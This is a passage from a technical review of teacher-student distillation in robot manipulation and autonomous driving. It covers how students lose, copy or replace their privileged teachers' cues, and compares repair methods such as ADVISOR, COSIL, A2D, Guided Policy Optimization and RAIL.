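Six other students, one per object, worked from two depth cameras above the hand. They succeeded 90% of the time with a mug and 85% with a toy aeroplane, but only 50% to 67% with three toy bricks. A symmetrical brick can look the same in two orientations, but the teacher receives the orientation as numbers and may turn the brick differently in each. The student then gets conflicting labels for the same view. Chen, Xu and Agrawal counted any result that looked right as a success, but this didn't make the teacher's labels consistent.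 Bricks may also be harder to turn than mugs.

Camera students were also slow to train. *Visual Dexterity* (2022), a paper on a later system for turning objects with a real robot hand, reports that an earlier camera student needed more than a week on one GPU to learn a single object. Its researchers split their own student's training into two stages to speed it up.

Cameras also miss contact, because the fingers cover the places where they touch the object. A student with touch sensors can recover some of the information its teacher had. In *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher an estimate of the object's position and orientation, a description of its shape, and the force on each fingertip. The student kept the forces but received a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera in place of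 the object's current state and shape. On a real robot, it picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts. It succeeded in 11 without touch and 14 without vision. With neither, it succeeded in 8, because it still received a reference motion to follow. Touch mattered at least as much as vision, though this was a single simple task.

### Digging through clutter

A robot searching a box of objects needs interactive perception, since it can see a buried object only after moving others aside. A teacher that can see everything could reach straight for the target. *RetrDex* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trained its teacher to dig by rewarding it for moving objects around, for clearing the space near the target, and for each pixel of the target that an overhead camera could see. A trial succeeded when at least 95% of the target was visible.

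The teacher received the target's position and movement, the positions of the robot's fingertips and the five nearest objects, and a learned summary of which objects covered which. The student received only the last 15 steps of the arm's joint angles and the target's location in the overhead image. It was trained by imitating the teacher's successful runs. According to Bai and colleagues, the student learned to stir and poke but did not acquire the teacher's explicit reasoning about what was covering the target.

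The student could copy the digging because the teacher did it and because stirring roughly above the target often works, however the clutter is arranged. It could not adapt its movements to the other objects because it knew nothing about them. Without the learned summary of this information, the teacher's success fell from 91% to 76% on familiar targets and from 74% to 50% on large unfamiliar ones.

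On a real robot, the student succeeded in 54 of 70 trials with seven household objects. It sometimes stirred too much and displaced the target, or lost track of the target when other objects covered it. These results don't show how much performance was lost in distillation, because Bai and colleagues tested the teacher only in simulation and the student only on the real robot. Their account of what the student failed to learn follows from the student's inputs, and they did not test that account separately.

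The training procedure also gave the teacher little incentive to keep its hand out of the camera's way. Every ten steps, the simulator moved the hand aside, counted the target's visible pixels and put the hand back, so the teacher learned to uncover objects without having to account for its hand blocking the view.

Students do better when their cameras show the surrounding objects. In *DexSinGrasp*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a hand to separate a block from its neighbours and lift it. The teacher received the block's exact state and its distance from each neighbour. The student received a 3D point cloud of the whole scene instead, but kept the distances between the hand and the block. In tightly packed scenes, the student succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the teachers, and took the same number of steps. With randomly arranged blocks, the figures were 88% and 96%.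 On the real robot, two cameras at the sides supplied the point cloud, so the hand was less likely to hide the same blocks from both. The researchers ran the same tasks on this robot but did not report a success rate.

### Working while the arm blocks the camera

If a robot can't keep its arm out of the camera's view, it can sometimes act on what it saw earlier. TRACE, the system in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, pushes objects apart on a table until a gripper has room to pick up the target. A fixed camera has all the objects in view at the start, but the arm hides some of them while it pushes.

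The teacher always receives the position of every object. The student has a memory and receives the positions of visible objects, the time since it last saw each hidden object, the gripper's position and its own previous action. It also receives a plan, which the system makes before the robot moves by building a simulated copy of the scene from the first clear view and running the teacher in it once. At each step, the student receives the part of this run that shows where the gripper and objects should be now and where the gripper should go next.

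The researchers tested this on 511 simulated scenes. They shifted each object by up to 15 mm in each direction after making the plan, and hid every object for five steps in a row at some point in each run:

| Policy | What it received while pushing | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | every object | 96.7% |
| TRACE student, with DAgger | visible objects and the plan | 90.7% |
| Same student without memory | visible objects and the plan | 85.8% |
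| Same student, behaviour cloning only | visible objects and the plan | 66.7% |
| Replay of the plan | nothing | 43.4% |

The student's success rate was 6 points below its teacher's. Memory added about 5 points. With the same number of labels, a student trained on situations that students had reached succeeded 87.8% of the time, 21 points more than one that cloned the teacher's recordings. Four times as many recordings raised the cloned student only to 78.8%. Much of the cloned student's shortfall therefore came from a lack of practice at recovering from errors rather than from the information hidden from it.

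Other systems prepare their students for missing views. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2025) gave a student memory so it could infer a scene's state from a series of imperfect detections. *Dex4D* (Kuang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave its teacher points from the whole surface of an object, and hid many of them from the student to imitate a hand covering them. Halving the usual 64 points hardly affected the student, and it could still work with fewer than ten. On the real robot, the student could fail when the tracking program lost the object altogether.

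TRACE's teacher also worked on a real arm, but it needed to see everything. No simulator could report the hidden objects, so the system had to pull the arm back whenever it blocked the view, an average of 16.8 times per trial. The teacher succeeded in 95% of 40 trials and took 193 seconds per trial, while the student succeeded in 90% and took 67 seconds, without pulling back during the pushing.

The student saved this time by working with an incomplete view, and it never learned when a new view would be worth the delay. All 16 of its available movements were pushes, so it could not withdraw its arm to look. Its success also depended on a complete first view and on known object shapes. The researchers say that deciding when to take a new view is an important next step.

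## Does the student copy the teacher's shortcuts, lose them or find its own?

In most documented failures, the student either can't reproduce something the teacher did because it lacks the necessary information, or matches the teacher by relying on a different cue. Researchers have reported few cases in which a student demonstrably inherited a flaw from its teacher.

To tell these outcomes apart, it helps to know whether the student can observe the cue that the teacher acts on. It also helps to alter one cue, leave the rest of the scene alone, and see whose behaviour changes.

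| Outcome | Can the student observe the teacher's cue? | Effect of altering a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | yes | altering the teacher's cue changes what both of them do |
| Lost | no, or not well enough | altering the teacher's cue changes only what the teacher does |
| Replaced | sometimes | altering a cue that the teacher ignores changes what the student does |

Recordings alone are often not enough to answer the second question. In the brake-light example from de Haan and colleagues, the recordings fit either a driver who brakes for pedestrians or one who brakes in response to the brake light. Switching the light on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes would show which.

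A student that can't observe the teacher's cue loses the teacher's rule but may learn a substitute during training, so two of these outcomes can occur together.

### Behaviour that disappears

The robot that never learned to look around and the driver that could not see a hidden pedestrian both lost part of their teacher's behaviour. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) describe a simpler case in *PlanT 2.0*. They trained a driving student on PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA teacher. The student received a list of nearby objects and a coarse road map instead of camera images. When oncoming vehicles stray into the car's lane on some country roads, the teacher accounts for roadside fences as it makes room. The student's list did not include fences, and the student repeatedly hit them.

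Losing a teacher's habit can also help. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), a teacher controls robots that pick up and deliver an object together, and it receives the current stage of the task from the simulator. The stage can't go back from the last part of the task to the start, so the teacher can't begin again if the object falls far from its target. The student doesn't receive the stage and has to infer it from its observations, so it can restart the task when it observes a fallen object.

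Averaging removed a different habit from the students that Jaeger and colleagues studied. Their teacher always aimed for one of four speeds: 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. The student's planned speeds covered the whole range, and it slowed down when approaching a green light that might change. Another student, which always had to take the most probable of the teacher's four speeds, hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre, compared with 0.70 for the original student. Using the average of the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, lowered the rate to 0.83.

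### Steering at the next navigation point

The best-studied replacement shortcut is target-point bias, in which a student driver steers toward the next navigation point instead of using its view of the road. A CARLA teacher follows an exact route, but most recent students receive only target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The teacher's recorded path always passes through these points, so a student can match much of the teacher's steering this way.

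Jaeger and colleagues discovered the habit while investigating why students trained only on recordings recovered so well from steering errors. When they forced cars out of their lane, a situation missing from the training data, the students planned a path straight to the nearest target point. If the point was close, this brought the car back to the middle of the lane. Students given target points completed 84% of their routes and never left the route. Otherwise identical students given only a command, such as "turn right", completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

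When the next point lies beyond a bend, however, a straight path to it cuts the corner and takes the car into the oncoming lane. One student made this error even though its network also produced a fairly accurate map of the road as a side task. The part of the network that planned the path made little use of this information. Jaeger and colleagues suspected the cause was a step that averaged the visual features over the whole scene, which discarded their locations. Replacing it with a step that preserved locations raised route completion to 93% and roughly halved collisions with fixed objects.

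The bias remained after this repair. Nguyen and colleagues found that it caused two common failures in a student that already had the better design. If the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent. If the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply towards it, regardless of obstacles and traffic. Both failures occurred in clear weather on open roads, so poor visibility was not the cause.

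The paper traces the bias to two features of the student. A single target point gives too little information about the route, such as when a lane change should begin. The point also entered the network very late, after six large layers had combined the planned path with information about the scene. A small recurrent network then used the point to adjust the path, but it was too narrow to carry much detail about the scene, so the point dominated its output.

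Nguyen and colleagues first removed the small network and fed the target point in alongside the visual features. They then supplied three points (the previous, current and next ones) and switched to each new point earlier. The scores are averages over three training runs:

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| One point, added late | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| One point, added early | 40.7 | 87.3 |
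| Three points, added early | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Changing where the navigation point enters the network accounts for most of the gain on Longest6 v2. Supplying three points instead of one adds a further 1.4 to the score there, which is less than the variation between training runs, although the gain on Bench2Drive is clearer. Earlier attempts to supply more navigation points had achieved little, which fits the view that where they enter matters, but the table doesn't show how the old network would have performed with three.

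Most kinds of infraction became less common, but cars left their route more often. The shortcut had corrected steering errors by pulling cars back to the lane centre, and the improved student had no equally strong way to recover. The old correction could also be dangerous, because the late network adjusted only the steering. The student chose its speed without using the target point, so a car that had strayed might turn hard towards the point at a speed unsuited to the turn.

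### Mistaking an effect for a cause

The brake-light driver is an example of causal confusion, in which a student relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action but doesn't cause it. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee. If the cup always stands beside a bowl during training, the robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found several such substitutes by changing their student's list of objects one item at a time. PDM-Lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in its recordings a car that has turned towards that lane always has a clear road. The researchers placed the student behind an obstacle with traffic approaching and rotated its car by hand. In all four types of scene they tried, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees.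 The oncoming vehicles were in the student's input throughout, so missing information can't explain the error. The student had also trained on slightly rotated positions, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The student had learned a similarly crude rule for construction sites. The simulator's sites all look alike, with a warning sign followed by traffic cones. When the researchers moved a site to the opposite lane, the student swerved as if the site were still in its own lane. When they deleted the cones and left the sign, the student did not react.

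In another scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the student. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scene, so the student learned to brake before anything moved. But the simulator times the car's departure by the student's speed, so braking early delays the departure. The student then comes closer to the parked car than it ever did in training. Within 6 metres, it plans to drive on at 36 km/h, and the cars collide.

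These tests used exact object positions, and a student that sees through a camera might learn different substitutes. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect camera students to have the same problems, because most of the problems come from the teacher's recordings, which camera students also learn from.

### Repeating the last action

A student's own previous action is often the easiest substitute. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A student that always repeats the teacher's last action predicts every step correctly except the one when the light changes. In a recording of 100 steps, it would be right 99% of the time, but on the road it would keep repeating its own last action and never start moving.

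This shortcut is possible only if the teacher's actions change slowly and the student can work out the previous action from what it observes. Two successive camera frames can be enough to work it out, because they show whether the car moved. The memory that helps a student infer hidden facts can therefore also let it act without them.

Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in six simulated bodies, including a walker, a humanoid and a running animal called Half-Cheetah. They trained students by behavioral cloning on the two latest observations, then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The students' actions were easier to predict than the teachers' on all six bodies. The prediction error was about 3 times lower for the Half-Cheetah student than for its teacher, and nearly 40 times lower for the humanoid student. The students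 whose actions became most predictable also tended to earn the smallest share of their teacher's reward.

The failures also looked like repetition. A walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some Half-Cheetah students never moved from their resting position.

### Past actions as false evidence

A student that remembers its actions can make a subtler mistake. The cloned student in the lighthouse corridor, for example, kept walking in the direction of its random first step. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the teacher learns, correctly, that the prize is always in the box that was opened.

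Now the model chooses a box itself, at random because it has no information about what the boxes contain. Whichever box it picks, it then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true probability is one half. Unlike the teacher's choice, the model's choice is not evidence about the contents, because only the teacher knew them.

The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, meaning an event imposed from outside that says nothing about what came before it. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are:

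- As if the teacher had acted: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- As an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the teacher would have chosen this action if θ were true. A model should still learn from the consequences of its actions, which enter through the last factor.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, showed why this mistake is worse under behaviour cloning than under DAgger. In a five-button version of their test problem, one button is correct throughout an episode. The teacher knows which one, and presses it 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. After every press, a signal shows "right" or "wrong", and it is accurate 80% of the time.

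Suppose the student presses button 1 at random and the signal reads "wrong". In the teacher's recordings, this sequence usually means the signal was mistaken, because the teacher rarely presses a wrong button. The weight for button 1 is 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.192, and the weight for each other button is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. A cloned student therefore gives button 1 an 86% probability of being correct and will probably press it again. After a second "wrong", the probability rises to 99%.

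Under DAgger, the student's own random presses produce the histories, and the teacher labels each history with the button the teacher would press. Button 1 is correct in only 6% of the histories where the student pressed it and the signal was "wrong". Most labels for these histories are therefore other buttons, and the student learns to switch. Both students have learned an accurate average of their training data, but only the DAgger student's data resembles what it will encounter when it acts.

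In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, a learner using the DAgger calculation matched the teacher whenever the signal carried any information. With the cloning calculation, a small change in the reliability of the teacher or the signal could determine whether the learner succeeded. In one failed case, the learner picked a button at random, with a one-in-five chance of being right, and was still pressing it after 2,000 steps of contrary evidence. Cloning worked in more cases when the teacher made more mistakes, because the teacher's actions were then weaker evidence.

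They also proved that DAgger and cloning differ in general on very long tasks. Under DAgger, the average reward lost per step is at most ε·H, where ε is the imitation error that remains in the long run and H is the most reward the teacher can lose while recovering from one mistake. Early errors don't affect this bound. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the first, and for some problems the loss is that large.

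DAgger can match the teacher only if the student's observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and the student can recover from its early mistakes. In this problem, pressing any button produces a signal, so the student gathers information without trying to, unlike the student in the lighthouse corridor.

Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated running. The teacher knew the speed at which a Half-Cheetah should run, while the student knew only whether it was above or below that speed. A student trained by behavioral cloning earned less reward on average when it was also given its last five steps. A student trained with DAgger had no such sharp drop, and with enough time its history helped it predict the teacher's actions.

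### A hand that could feel instead of look

The student's joint readings can provide another substitute cue. In *AnyViewDex* (Patil, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the student learned to grasp objects with a robot hand, using joint readings and a single camera placed at varying angles. During training, an additional network had to predict the object's true position from the student's memory, which was meant to teach the camera network about distance. But once the fingers touch an object, the joint angles show roughly where it is, so the prediction could become accurate without the camera.

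Patil and colleagues argue that training prevented this shortcut. Every attempt began with the arm in the same pose and the object in a random place, so the joints gave no information at first about where the object was. They also fitted a linear formula that predicted the object's position from the camera features alone. It explained 81% of the variation, with an average error of 4.7 cm.

This shows that the camera features contain the position, but not that the student uses them at every stage of a grasp. Covering parts of the image reduced success, for example from 92% to 62% when closing a laptop lid, but the policies tested had learned by reinforcement learning without joint readings, so they could not have had this shortcut. A failure on the real robot is better evidence. When the camera was far outside its training range, the distilled student closed its hand on empty air beside the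 object, so the image must have been guiding its reach. Covering the camera after the first touch would show whether the student still relied on it.

### Faults that pass from teacher to student

The clearest evidence of copying comes from driving habits that are safe for the teacher but dangerous for the student. The teacher, PDM-Lite, passes very close to obstacles, which works because its calculations are exact. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their student planned similarly tight paths but with small errors, and sometimes scraped the obstacle, especially when returning to its lane too early. The teacher used the same controller without these collisions, so the researchers attribute the failures to the student's planned path.

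The student also copied the shape of the teacher's lane changes, which hardly varied in the recordings. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the car closer to an obstacle, so that it had to turn more sharply, the student still planned the usual gradual change and drove into the obstacle, even though it could observe the obstacle's position in both cases. Training a second student on a teacher that leaves more room, and checking whether the collisions disappear, would be a stronger test of copying. The researchers recommend wider margins but did not run this comparison.

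A teacher can also have habits that don't show in its behaviour. In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) trained a four-legged robot to carry loads along narrow beams. The robot's software limits every action to between −3 and 3, so a teacher that outputs 5 moves exactly as if it had output 3. The reward therefore gives the teacher little reason to avoid oversized outputs. But a student trained to imitate the original 5 is penalised for outputting 3, even though the robot would move the same way. Ren and colleagues added a penalty for oversized teacher outputs and also limited the teacher's actions to the same range before the student imitated them. They did this as a precaution and did not report a student that had learned the habit.

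Simulator exploits are a more serious concern. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning exploit faults in the simulator. In *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024), for example, a policy learned to open a toaster by pushing on its underside, which worked only because the simulated joint was slightly out of place. A student with a camera could probably copy this movement because it can see the toaster, and the movement would keep working as long as the student trained in the same simulator. But the exploit appeared in a policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, and the paper does not show that it passed to a student.

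Other results are consistent with students copying exploits but don't establish it. *ExoStart* (2025) reports that teachers with higher scores in simulation did not always lead to better performance on a real robot hand. In *DEXTERA* (2026), a distilled student closed a laptop in 96% of simulated attempts but only 30% of real ones. An exploit copied from the teacher could cause such a drop, but so could differences between simulation and reality in how images look or how motors respond.

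There is therefore little evidence that students directly copy simulator exploits. One reason may be that researchers seldom measure the signs of an exploit. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviewed 113 papers that trained or tested policies for robot hands, 23 of which used teacher-student distillation. Some checked planned movements for interpenetration, where a simulated finger passes partly into an object, but none measured it in the trained policy's movements. We therefore can't infer much about how often copying occurs from the lack of reported cases.

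### Why imitation error cannot tell the outcomes apart

Imitation error can be low in all three cases. A student that copies a faulty rule agrees with its teacher perfectly. A student that uses a substitute cue acts as the teacher does wherever the two cues occur together, which may be almost everywhere in the recordings. Losing a rule adds little to the average error if the hidden fact rarely matters. If a hidden pedestrian makes the teacher brake in one frame out of a thousand, a student that never brakes for hidden pedestrians disagrees in only that frame.

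A cloned driver with lower prediction error can even drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two cloned drivers with the same network design, one of which also received the car's recent positions. That driver predicted unseen recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But when it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, although the collision counts varied widely.

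Measuring a student's error separately for different kinds of moments can expose some shortcuts. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a driving student's error for moments when the teacher changes its action and for all other moments. A student that repeats its last action does badly when the teacher changes its action, but an overall average hides this. Separating the error would not reveal a fault copied from the teacher, because the student would still agree with the teacher. Measuring the error under DAgger, on situations the student reaches, has the same limitation.

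A good benchmark score doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The student that treated its own heading as a sign of a clear road scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above its teacher's 73, because those routes don't include the simulator's newer obstacle scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the shortcut only by creating a situation in which the heading and the traffic disagreed. This was easy because their student read a list of objects. For a student that reads camera images, the same change means altering one part of an image while keeping the rest consistent. That is much harder, and such tests remain rare.

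## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tried to close the imitation gap by changing how the student learns, by changing the teacher, or by giving the hidden information only to a network that scores the student. Most of these repairs use reward to teach the student what to do when it can't act as the teacher does. That usually requires simulating the student's camera images throughout reinforcement learning, which distillation was meant to avoid. The repairs are also aimed at behaviour that the student loses, and they do little about a faulty rule that the student can copy.

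### Imitating only where the student can follow

ADVISOR, which solved the Poisoned Doors game, leaves the teacher unchanged and adjusts how closely the student imitates it in each state. Weihs and colleagues gave the student's network a second output, called the auxiliary actor, which learns only by imitation. Its accuracy indicates how well any student could predict the teacher from the same observations. The main policy then minimises

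E[ w(s) · CE(s) + (1 − w(s)) · L(s) ],

where CE is the cross-entropy imitation loss and L is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The weight is

w(s) = exp(−α · D_KL(π_T(· | s) ‖ π_aux(· | o))),

where π_aux is the auxiliary actor's policy and α sets how quickly the weight falls as the two policies diverge.

If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the weight is p^α, where p is the probability that the auxiliary actor gives to that action. In the four-door game, the auxiliary actor gives each free door a probability of one third, so with α = 5 the weight is about 0.004 and the student chooses a door almost entirely by reward. But the code for the first door never changes, so the auxiliary actor can learn to predict any labels the teacher gives for its digits. This probably explains how ADVISOR found a code that reinforcement learning alone missed.

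The formula works less well when the hidden fact is rare. In the parked-van example, the auxiliary actor gives braking a probability of 0.1. In the nine scenes without a pedestrian, the imitation weight is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so imitation still trains the student to drive on. In the scene with the pedestrian, the weight is 0.00001, so the teacher's braking label has almost no effect. The student will learn to slow down only if the reward outweighs the imitation loss. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that measures the distance over all states with the same observation, which would give all ten scenes the same weight.

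In a simulator of real homes, ADVISOR reached a given location in 88% of attempts, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a type of object, reinforcement learning ended training at 32% and ADVISOR at 30%. But ADVISOR learned faster, and after a tenth of the training it succeeded in 23% of attempts, compared with 11% for reinforcement learning.

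ADVISOR also worked when the teacher gave random instructions near the goal of a lava maze. It scored 0.94 out of 1, while imitation scored 0.02. The auxiliary actor could not predict the random instructions, so ADVISOR gave them little weight. It would give more weight to a consistent mistake, because the auxiliary actor can predict it. If a driving teacher always follows the car ahead through red lights, ADVISOR will train the student to do the same.

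### Blending imitation with reward

Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, proposed COSIL, which subtracts disagreement with the teacher from the student's reward:

r(s, a) − α D(π_T(· | s), π_S(· | h)).

Here h is the student's history and D measures the difference between the two policies. Training raises α when the average difference is above a chosen target and lowers α when it is below. As with the penalty in *SOLO*, the student also has an incentive to reach states where it can match the teacher, for example by first gathering information the teacher already has.

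In one of their six tasks, a robot arm had to pick up the movable one of two blocks that looked the same in its depth image. The teacher knew which block that was, but the student had to pull at one and try the other if it didn't move. Reinforcement learning without a teacher failed completely, because random movements almost never picked up the right block. COSIL and ADVISOR each succeeded in nine of ten simulated attempts. On a real arm, COSIL succeeded in eight of ten and ADVISOR in six, though the researchers expect this gap would shrink in a larger test.

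Two experiments show that the right amount of imitation depends on the task. In a maze where the student's best route was almost the same as the teacher's, plain behaviour cloning beat both methods. In another task, a robot finger had to find the larger of two bumps, and the researchers added a penalty of 100 for staying at the larger bump without first visiting the smaller one. The teacher went straight to the larger bump. Reinforcement learning without a teacher did better than COSIL, and ADVISOR did not learn the task.

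TGRL, another method from 2023, adjusts the balance between imitation and reward during training. According to Li and colleagues, it does this by comparing the student with a learner that uses only reward. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the teacher less directly. One policy imitates the teacher, and a second earns a bonus for reaching situations from which the imitator would do well. Li and colleagues say the two policies have to split the simulated experience equally, which makes training less efficient.

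The simplest combination is to distil first and then continue with reinforcement learning. This more than doubled a driving student's score in *CLEAR*, but it did poorly on all six of Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues' tasks, where performance dropped suddenly when reinforcement learning began, possibly because a cloned student has no matching critic, the network that estimates future reward. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, cite evidence that starting without a critic can make training ineffective. Imitation can also teach the student to avoid actions it needs, such as trying the first door in Poisoned Doors.

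### Asking the teacher less often

*Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) changes when the student consults its teacher. Its imitation method, CritiQ, requests a label only at critical moments, such as when the student is about to open the wrong box. DAgger instead collects labels everywhere, including where the teacher's labels conflict because of the hidden fact.

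The lighthouse corridor shows why fewer labels can help. A cloned student walks straight to one end and goes wrong only if the goal isn't there. A label where it goes wrong would teach it to turn round, and it would then have the best policy available to it. Labels in the middle of the corridor would make it wander again.

In three robot tasks, Kim and colleagues found that cloned students tried one of the C possible hiding places and succeeded with probability 1/C. DAgger students moved back and forth. CritiQ students searched several places and completed most tasks every time, but small errors built up in a long task that required opening drawers precisely.

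The reinforcement learning method ReTRy succeeded every time in all three tasks. It runs the teacher from states that the student has reached, then starts the student's practice from points along those runs. It trained more slowly than CritiQ. In the drawer task, CritiQ began to search moderately well within 100 minutes, while ReTRy needed about 400. Both methods work only if the student can recover from a wrong guess, so they would not help in Poisoned Doors, where the student loses 2 points for the first wrong door.

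### Training the teacher on the student's results

*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) changes the teacher instead. In its Frozen Lake game, each step loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20 and stepping on weak ice loses 100. The teacher can see the weak ice and crosses safely, earning 10.66 on average. The student can't see it but copies the crossing and averages −26.6, when walking round the lake would earn 4.

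Adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D) lets the student act, then updates the teacher by reinforcement learning on the results. When the student crosses the lake and falls in, the penalty counts against the teacher's advice to cross. The teacher gradually switches to the route around the lake, even though it can see the ice, and the student can copy that route exactly.

A2D also solved a game in which pressing a button reveals the goal. An ordinary teacher never presses the button and scores 6. Its student guesses the goal and averages −54, although pressing the button first would score 2. A2D was the only method tested that reliably found the best policy in both games, and it needed about as much simulated experience as training an ordinary teacher.

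It did less well when Li and colleagues tested it on simulated bodies with noisy sensors. They argue that A2D has no strong mechanism to keep the teacher close to the student, so the gap between them can build up. Their own method, Guided Policy Optimization, adds one in the last of four repeated steps:

1. The teacher acts and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher, using the full state.
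3. The student imitates the improved teacher.
4. The teacher's policy returns to the student's, so that it again acts the same way in all states that look the same to the student.

In the earlier game, the left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, and the right door gives 1. Suppose the student opens each door half of the time. One update might raise the teacher's probability of opening the left door from 0.50 to 0.60 when left is correct, but lower it only to 0.45 when right is correct, because the reward is smaller. The student learns the average, 0.525. The teacher then moves to 0.525 in both states to match the student, and the next round moves both of them further left. If the teacher did not move back to match the student, its probability of opening the left door would end up at 1 when left is correct and 0 when right is correct, and the student would be back at 0.5.

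Li and colleagues proved that, with exact updates and an unlimited teacher network, the student improves as it would if trained directly with reinforcement learning. In practice, they only keep the teacher within a chosen distance of the student and also train the student on reward.

In tests on simulated bodies, the student received noisy readings and no velocities. Guided Policy Optimization generally did best, while methods with a fixed, pre-trained teacher did well on only two bodies. Guided Policy Optimization also did best on most of 15 memory games. On one of the hardest, it lost to plain reinforcement learning because the student's memory didn't retain the information it needed, and the teacher got too far ahead for the student to follow. A tighter limit on the distance between teacher and student would have helped there, but a looser one helped on easier games.

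### RAIL: a teacher that uses only shared information

RAIL builds the restriction into the teacher's input. The earlier paper by Mammadov and colleagues describes each observation as having a shared part and a private part:

o_T = [c, p_T], o_S = [c, p_S].

In the TunnelVision game, for example, an agent crosses a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it. The shared part c includes those three cells and the agent's position, and the teacher's private part p_T contains the other neighbours.

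Two networks, called encoders, turn the teacher's and student's observations into lists of numbers called embeddings, z_T and z_S. A single policy chooses actions from either embedding. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts on the teacher's embeddings, and the program stores both observations of every state.
2. The policy stays fixed while the encoders train on these pairs.
3. The encoders stay fixed while reinforcement learning improves the policy, using the teacher's embeddings.

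The student then runs the same policy with its own encoder, so there is no separate imitation stage.

The encoders minimise the sum of three losses. The contrastive loss trains them to pick out the student observation that belongs to each teacher observation:

−log [ exp(z_Tᵢ · z_Sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z_Tᵢ · z_Sⱼ / τ) ].

The sum covers all student observations in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. A second term does the same with the roles reversed. Private facts don't help with this matching because they can't be inferred from the other observation.

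The alignment loss brings the two embeddings of the same state as close together as possible, because even embeddings that roughly match can differ enough to change the policy's action. The stability loss discourages encoder updates that change what the policy does, so the policy doesn't have to keep adjusting to a changing input.

The reward must not train the encoders, because a teacher gets more reward when its embedding includes information the student lacks. Mammadov and colleagues tested this by letting the reward's gradients, the signals that adjust a network, reach the encoders. In a game called Corners, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%.

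In Corners, the agent has to find a target in one of four corners, and only the teacher sees which. In CollectHealth, it collects five boxes in a room. The teacher receives their positions, and the student receives its five latest camera images. In QuarterCheetah, the teacher reads the joints of a running animal, while the student sees the right half of four images. The table gives success rates, the share of boxes collected, or total reward:

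| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same information, all four methods in the upper rows matched or approached their teachers. This supports the view that missing information caused the methods' failures. In another test, a network trained to predict the target corner from RAIL's teacher embeddings at the start of an episode was right 25.4% of the time, almost exactly chance.

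RAIL's advantage over reinforcement learning is less certain. The two tied on the grid games. On QuarterCheetah, the researchers gave direct reinforcement learning a learning rate 15 times lower than RAIL's because training was unstable at the usual rate. They ran COSIL with the same target difference on every task, although its inventors had tuned it for each one. They also didn't compare RAIL with ADVISOR, A2D, Guided Policy Optimization or privileged critics, and they ran all the tests in simulation.

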